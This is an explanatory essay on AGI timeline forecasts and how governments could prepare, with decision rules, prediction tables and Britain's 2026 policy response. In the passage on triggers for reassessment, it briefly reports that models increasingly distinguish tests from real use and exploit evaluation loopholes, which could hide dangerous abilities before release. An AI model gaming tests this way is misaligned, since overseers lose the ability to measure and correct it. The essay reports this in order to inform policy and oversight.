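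A result that surprising can mean that either the model or the measurement was wrong. Suppose METR would report a figure this high with probability 0.8 if the effect were real and 0.1 if it weren't. Someone who fully trusted the model's 4% would then put the probability that the effect is real at only 25%. Lifland and colleagues moved much further toward believing in the effect, so they must have trusted their model less, and they do discuss several ways it may have gone wrong.

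They also extrapolated other trends. The models' improving judgement about which experiments to run and the rising share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI had automated both pointed to 2027, while the speed-ups that staff report pointed to mid-2028. These methods rely heavily on recent data from a single company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Other forecasters have also moved their dates earlier. The group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.

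Between April 2025 and November 2026, Kokotajlo's predicted date moved nearly three years later, then earlier again by about as much. This is better than always predicting that AGI is twenty years away, since the group explained each change and corrected errors in both directions. But swings that large also suggest that the latest few months of data strongly influence the forecast, and another surprising report could move it a long way again.

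### Predictions that can still fail

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, used to be one of the best-known critics of early dates for AGI. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he and Tamay Besiroglu discussed why AGI would take another three decades. Erdil now gives 2040 as his date for full automation. That may not be exactly the same event, but he has clearly moved his forecast earlier.

Erdil and Kokotajlo give different odds of an intelligence explosion before 2029, mainly because they disagree about whether AI can fit many years of progress into a short time by continuing to improve AI with a fixed supply of chips and data. Patel, who brought them together in November 2026, expected a debate and was surprised by how much they agreed. Even Erdil's predictions for 2027 are ambitious. He expects AI that can beat any video game on the online shop Steam, and AI that can control robots well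 enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Other forecasts in November were also for superintelligence rather than AGI. Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows development, according to Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). Patel himself expects it by 2030 (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, 2026).

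| Check at | Prediction | If it comes true | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2027 | Christiano: a one-in-three chance of superintelligence | The engineering view is right about the date. | Almost no evidence, since he thought it unlikely. |
| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: AI can probably replace the best human AI researchers. | Strong evidence for an early AGI, because AI could look for any missing discovery. | Evidence against a rapid feedback loop, but little against AGI in the early 2030s. |
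| End of 2027 | Erdil: AI beats any game on Steam, and robots fold laundry at about human speed. | Favours the engineering view on learning and physical skill, if developers didn't train for each game and chore. | Favours the research view, especially if scores on text and mathematics keep rising. |
| March 2028 | OpenAI: an autonomous AI researcher | Strong evidence for the engineering view, if it chooses good questions itself. | Favours the research view modestly, since company dates often slip. |
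| End of 2028 | Khoja: even odds of a model scoring above 95% on the ten abilities | Known methods and perhaps one breakthrough were enough. | Weak evidence, since he expected failure half the time. |
| End of 2030 | Khoja: an 80% chance of the same | The same, two years later. | Good evidence that the remaining gaps were harder than they looked. |
| End of 2030 | Patel: superintelligence | The engineering view is right about the date. | Favours a later date, but says little about the kind of work that remains. |

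Khoja and Hiscott published their estimates in October 2025, and Khoja has since written that the latest models make him more confident in them. The estimates are among the most useful on the list because they come with a published scoring method and two dates. Suppose someone who holds the research view gives only a 10% chance of a score above 95% by the end of 2030, while Khoja gives 80%. Reaching that score in time would have a likelihood ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8 in Khoja's favour, and missing it would have a ratio of 0.2 ÷ 0.9, or about 0.22. A person who started with even odds would end up 89% confident in Khoja's view in the first case and 18% confident in the second.

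The disagreement between Kokotajlo and Erdil will be harder to settle. If Kokotajlo gives a 55% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 and Erdil gives 20%, the likelihood ratio for Kokotajlo's view against Erdil's would be 0.45 ÷ 0.8, or about 0.56, if none happened. Someone who began undecided between them would then still give Kokotajlo's view a 36% chance.

Several of these predictions also apply only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. If governments or companies do slow it, forecasters on both sides could say they would have been right, and nobody could check.

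## How to act before the question is settled

Someone can doubt that AGI is likely to arrive soon and still consider it a pressing issue. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives AI only about a one-in-five chance of transforming the world within five years. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from three years to a hundred. He still strongly recommends that governments prepare for an early date. He expects some ministers to hear that experts disagree and pick whichever date suits them. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

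### A rule for preparing

Let *p* be the probability that AGI arrives early, *L* the loss that preparation would avert if it did, and *C* the cost of preparing. On a simple comparison, preparing now is worthwhile if

*p* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a government could spend $1 billion on testing staff, emergency plans and computer security, and that this would avert $30 billion of losses if AGI arrived within five years. The expected savings exceed the cost if the probability of AGI by then is above 1/30, or about 3.3%, so someone who puts it at 10% and someone who puts it at 60% should both support the programme. If the programme would avert only $6 billion, the threshold would be about 17%, and only the second person should support it. The forecast matters most for measures that are expensive or don't work very well.

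*L* covers only the losses that preparation would avert. A catastrophe that nobody knows how to prevent adds nothing to it, however terrible.

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, applied similar reasoning to the danger that AI causes human extinction. His first rough estimate multiplies three numbers. He supposes that spending 1% more on safety lowers the risk by at least 0.01% of its value, that the risk is 1%, and that an average American's remaining life is worth about 180 years of consumption. The last figure comes from the $10 million or so that US agencies use as the value of a life. If *s* is the share of GDP worth spending, then

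*s* / (1 − *s*) = 0.01 × 0.01 × 180 ≈ 1.8%.

On his central assumptions, Jones's full model gives a much larger figure, 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years. The date of the danger matters less than one might expect. For the same size of risk, the best annual share is 16.9% if the danger is five years away and 10.2% if it is twenty years away.

The best amount to spend depends heavily on how large the risk is and how much of it money can remove. Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in about a third of the simulations. For example, no spending is worthwhile under his central assumptions if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%. Nobody knows how much risk a given sum would remove, so the model relies on a guess. It is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for setting a budget.

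### Waiting for evidence

The simple rule compares preparing now with never preparing, but a government can also wait for more evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the problem of when to act the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

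In the example, waiting saves $1 billion whenever AGI turns out not to be close. But preparation may work less well if it starts late, and the warning may be wrong. The table assumes a 10% chance that AGI will arrive early. The imperfect warning comes in 80% of the cases where AGI is about to arrive early, and falsely in 20% of the others.

| Choice | Expected benefit minus cost |
|---|---|
| Spend $1 billion now | $2.0 billion |
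| Wait for a perfect warning, with no harm from the delay | $2.9 billion |
| Wait for a perfect warning, but late preparation averts only half as much | $1.4 billion |
| Wait for an imperfect warning, with no harm from the delay | $2.1 billion |
| Spend $100 million now, so that the other $900 million still works in full after a perfect warning | $2.8 billion |

Waiting is much better only if the warning is reliable and the delay does little harm. With the imperfect warning, a delay that made preparation just 6% less effective would cancel the advantage of waiting. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the same point with home insurance, which nobody can buy once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. The last row suggests a compromise of starting the slow parts early, such as hiring experts and passing laws, and holding back the rest.

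Better forecasts are worth paying for only if they could change a decision. In the example, moving from 10% to 15% doesn't change the decision because both are above 3.3%. *How important are accurate AI timelines*, which models when a funder should spend its money, likewise finds little or no gain from changes in belief of less than 10%. It finds the greatest potential gains for people already convinced that AGI is close, presumably because they would otherwise spend quickly and have little left if they were wrong.

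A programme that takes four years must start four years before anyone needs it, which is a reason to begin now. But it will be useless if AGI arrives in three. Ord estimates that it takes about five years to write and publish a book and for it to have a real effect. On his forecast, a book begun today has roughly an 80% chance of being in time. He makes a similar case for founding research fields and training students. These slow projects do most good if AGI is late, so someone who prepares only for early AGI would neglect them.

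### RAND's advice

In their RAND report, which language models largely drafted under human direction, Sarma and colleagues describe how governments could plan for artificial general intelligence without agreeing on when it might arrive.

One argument for preparing early is that preparing too late would be a worse mistake than preparing too soon. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and governments have done nothing, companies may release dangerous systems without safeguards, and officials may have to improvise rules in a crisis. If it arrives in 2050 and governments began preparing in the 2020s, they will have paid early for testing laboratories and skilled staff, which are useful anyway.

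Sarma and colleagues also give the case against preparing too early. The drawbacks are easy to overlook because they are spread across many people. Strict rules can favour large companies that can afford lawyers, and they can hinder people who use AI for defence. They can also discourage research, and nobody can measure how much.

One solution is to look first for measures that would be useful in many possible futures, and to time the others according to different kinds of evidence.

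| Measure | When to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff, testing and monitoring | Now, whatever the forecast | They are useful whenever AGI arrives and whatever methods produce it. |
| Research funding, training and computing infrastructure | Continuously | Stopping and restarting is expensive, and the benefits take years. |
| Protection against dangerous abilities | When tests show the ability, before release | A model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous before anyone sells it. |
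| Support for displaced workers | When jobs or wages change | Officials can measure the effects, but must build the means to respond beforehand. |
| Strict safety rules that assume early AGI | Only with that assumption stated and a date for review | The rules may do more harm than good if AGI is late. |

This sorting settles the easier cases, such as hiring people who understand AI, which almost anyone can support. It helps less with a measure such as a long pause in development, whose value depends heavily on whether AGI is close. The advice for such measures is to state the assumption openly and reconsider it as evidence comes in, which is sensible but doesn't settle whether to adopt them.

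### Triggers for reassessment

Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider a late date for AGI if, for example, AI systems complete several-week software projects without human help or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

If the recent pace continues, models could complete two-week tasks on METR's tests around January 2027. But agents reliably complete only much shorter tasks when OpenAI's employees set them. Planners could therefore conclude that the first trigger is months or years away, depending on the tasks and success rate they choose.

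The second trigger is just as ambiguous. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at roughly twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. Measured by money, agents would account for two-thirds of the combined total. But at Google DeepMind, people were still involved in most code changes. A government using this trigger has to say in advance what it will count.

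Tests may also give the warning too late. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Two remedies are to set the threshold well below the level that would cause alarm and to test often, since abilities would grow eightfold between annual reviews if they doubled every four months.

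Sarma and colleagues don't want triggers to set off automatic responses. AI has already passed professional examinations and beaten tests that researchers expected to last for years, and no single success changed policy dramatically. The right response also depends on circumstances that nobody can foresee. These are fair objections, but a trigger with no consequence is easy to ignore. A government could commit to a public review within, say, sixty days of a trigger being met, without deciding the response in advance.

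### Objections to acting on urgency

A common objection to the rule is that it can justify anything. Someone who assumes a loss of $1 quadrillion can defend spending $10 billion on a chance of one in 100,000. Sarma and colleagues concede that the argument from unequal costs can support "almost any level of precautionary spending" if people take it far enough.

*Longtermism's Limited Role*, by Shulman and Thornley, offers a way to limit the rule. The largest losses usually come from counting all the people who might live in the distant future. Shulman and Thornley point out that this argument would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation, so democratic governments can't use it to set policy. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the kind officials apply to road safety, already supports much more spending on preventing catastrophes. Jones's zero results show that the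 rule doesn't always favour spending, but his average of 8.1% of GDP is more than twice what the United States spends on defence, and it rests on guesses about the risk and how to reduce it. Anyone who uses the rule for AI should also apply it to pandemics and nuclear war, since they compete for the same money.

The rule also gives wrong answers if people leave out the harm that preparation can do. Suppose the $1 billion programme in the example included restrictions that would cost the economy $5 billion if AGI turned out to be late. There is a 90% chance of incurring that cost, so the expected result would fall from a gain of $2 billion to a loss of $2.5 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligence would make things much worse if AI is a normal technology.

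Urgency can also concentrate power. Governments need AI companies' knowledge, which gives those companies influence. If officials believe that only a few companies understand an imminent danger, they may let those companies write the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed 350 foreign policy experts and published the results in July 2026. Almost 70% expected the leading AI laboratories to be the most powerful actors outside government by 2035, and the respondents' main worries included companies capturing their regulators. A month earlier, G7 leaders had invited the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies to discuss AI governance at their summit.

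The best reply is that some kinds of preparation reduce this dependence. Officials with their own testing staff don't have to take a company's word for what a model can do. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, from the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands, with resilience, which strengthens defences throughout society. Nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. One barrier that stops 90% of attacks stops none if it fails. Three independent defences that each stop only 60% together stop 93.6%, and if one fails, the other two still stop 84%. However, real defences are rarely independent, and they take time to build. The paper also blames slow government for the lack of investment in resilience, which is a serious difficulty if AGI arrives early.

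Money that funders rush into making language models safe can't go to research on other designs, or on the harm AI does now. If AGI is partly a promotional fiction, as some critics argue, treating it as urgent would make that fiction more profitable. Funders can limit the damage by reserving part of their money for researchers who reject the prevailing approach. This would also be worthwhile for funders who see AGI as a near engineering problem, since someone needs to look for mistakes in that view.

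Forecasts can bring about the race they describe. Gordon Moore's observation that chips kept improving at a steady rate became a target for the whole industry, and Moore called it more or less self-fulfilling. A forecast of AGI by 2028 can attract money and persuade each company that its rivals are about to succeed. Warnings don't necessarily slow such a race. Suppose two companies each believe that the other will release a dangerous system anyway, and that a disaster would ruin both, whoever caused it. Neither can protect itself by holding back, so a higher estimate of the risk gives neither a reason to stop.

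Withholding forecasts would do little about this, since the companies make their own, and would mainly leave everyone else less informed. Sarma and colleagues suggest forecasts that show how the date would change under different policies, so that people don't treat it as fixed. An agreement that binds every company would help more, because each could then stop without expecting a rival to carry on. Such an agreement may have support. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems.

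### What each view implies

| | If AGI is a near engineering problem | If AGI is a distant research goal | Sensible on both views |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Research funder** | Safety work on current models that can finish within a year or two | New fields, doctoral students and alternatives to language models | Better tests, and research on how to control AI systems |
| **Laboratory** | Strong safeguards before it lets AI run its research | Long-term work on new methods, and careful use of today's models | Independent audits, incident reports and records of how much research AI does |
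| **Government** | Access to models before release, and plans for a sudden loss of jobs | Rules for present uses, and support for varied research | Its own technical experts, and stronger defences against cyberattacks |

Few people should act entirely on one column. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new paradigm should still allow for an early discovery, as Alexander argued. Ord worries that people who already work on AI safety may have made the opposite mistake, going beyond hedging against an early date to betting on it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that work aimed at a later date can do a great deal of good, because people have time to gather more resources and understand the problem better.

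If only one laboratory reports how much of its research is done by AI, it may lose customers or attract regulators. Reporting rules that applied to all laboratories would remove much of that disadvantage. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, but most such commitments remain voluntary.

The last column has support from people who disagree about much else. In November 2025, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a co-author of *AI 2027* wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* with Narayanan and Kapoor for Asterisk. They agreed that developers should disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should check the systems. They also wanted better protection for whistleblowers, more expertise in government and a ban on AI control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They thought governments should watch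 for companies secretly using AI to improve itself rapidly.

One of their shared forecasts has already failed. They expected AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematical proofs of autumn 2026. Their recommendations didn't depend on that forecast, so they hold up better.

### Britain's response in 2026

On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon develop with little or no human involvement. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the response, and some of its measures depend on this forecast much more than others.

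Two government measures are worthwhile even if AGI is decades away. The government put another £500 million into testing advanced AI, building AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. It also planned to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would bring data centres under security rules and require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Burnham pointed to a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions. The attack's speed and nature suggested that the attackers had used AI.

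Burnham's main proposal was international. Britain will chair the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants it to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can control AI, notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves the public good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

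The second and third guardrails closely match what the two groups of forecasters agreed on. The first is much harder to meet. Faisal quotes a letter to Burnham in which the government's AI Security Institute warned that there are "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the institute also said current safety methods have "significant limitations". Countries could agree to the first guardrail as an aim, but no developer could yet prove compliance.

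An international agreement also takes a long time to reach. Lifland and colleagues expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers during 2027, the same year Britain hopes to negotiate. More than 80% of the experts in the CFR survey expected AI governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic regulators and courts would keep up with AI. Over 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Governments that wait for an accident will have to respond with whatever staff, laws and tests they already have.
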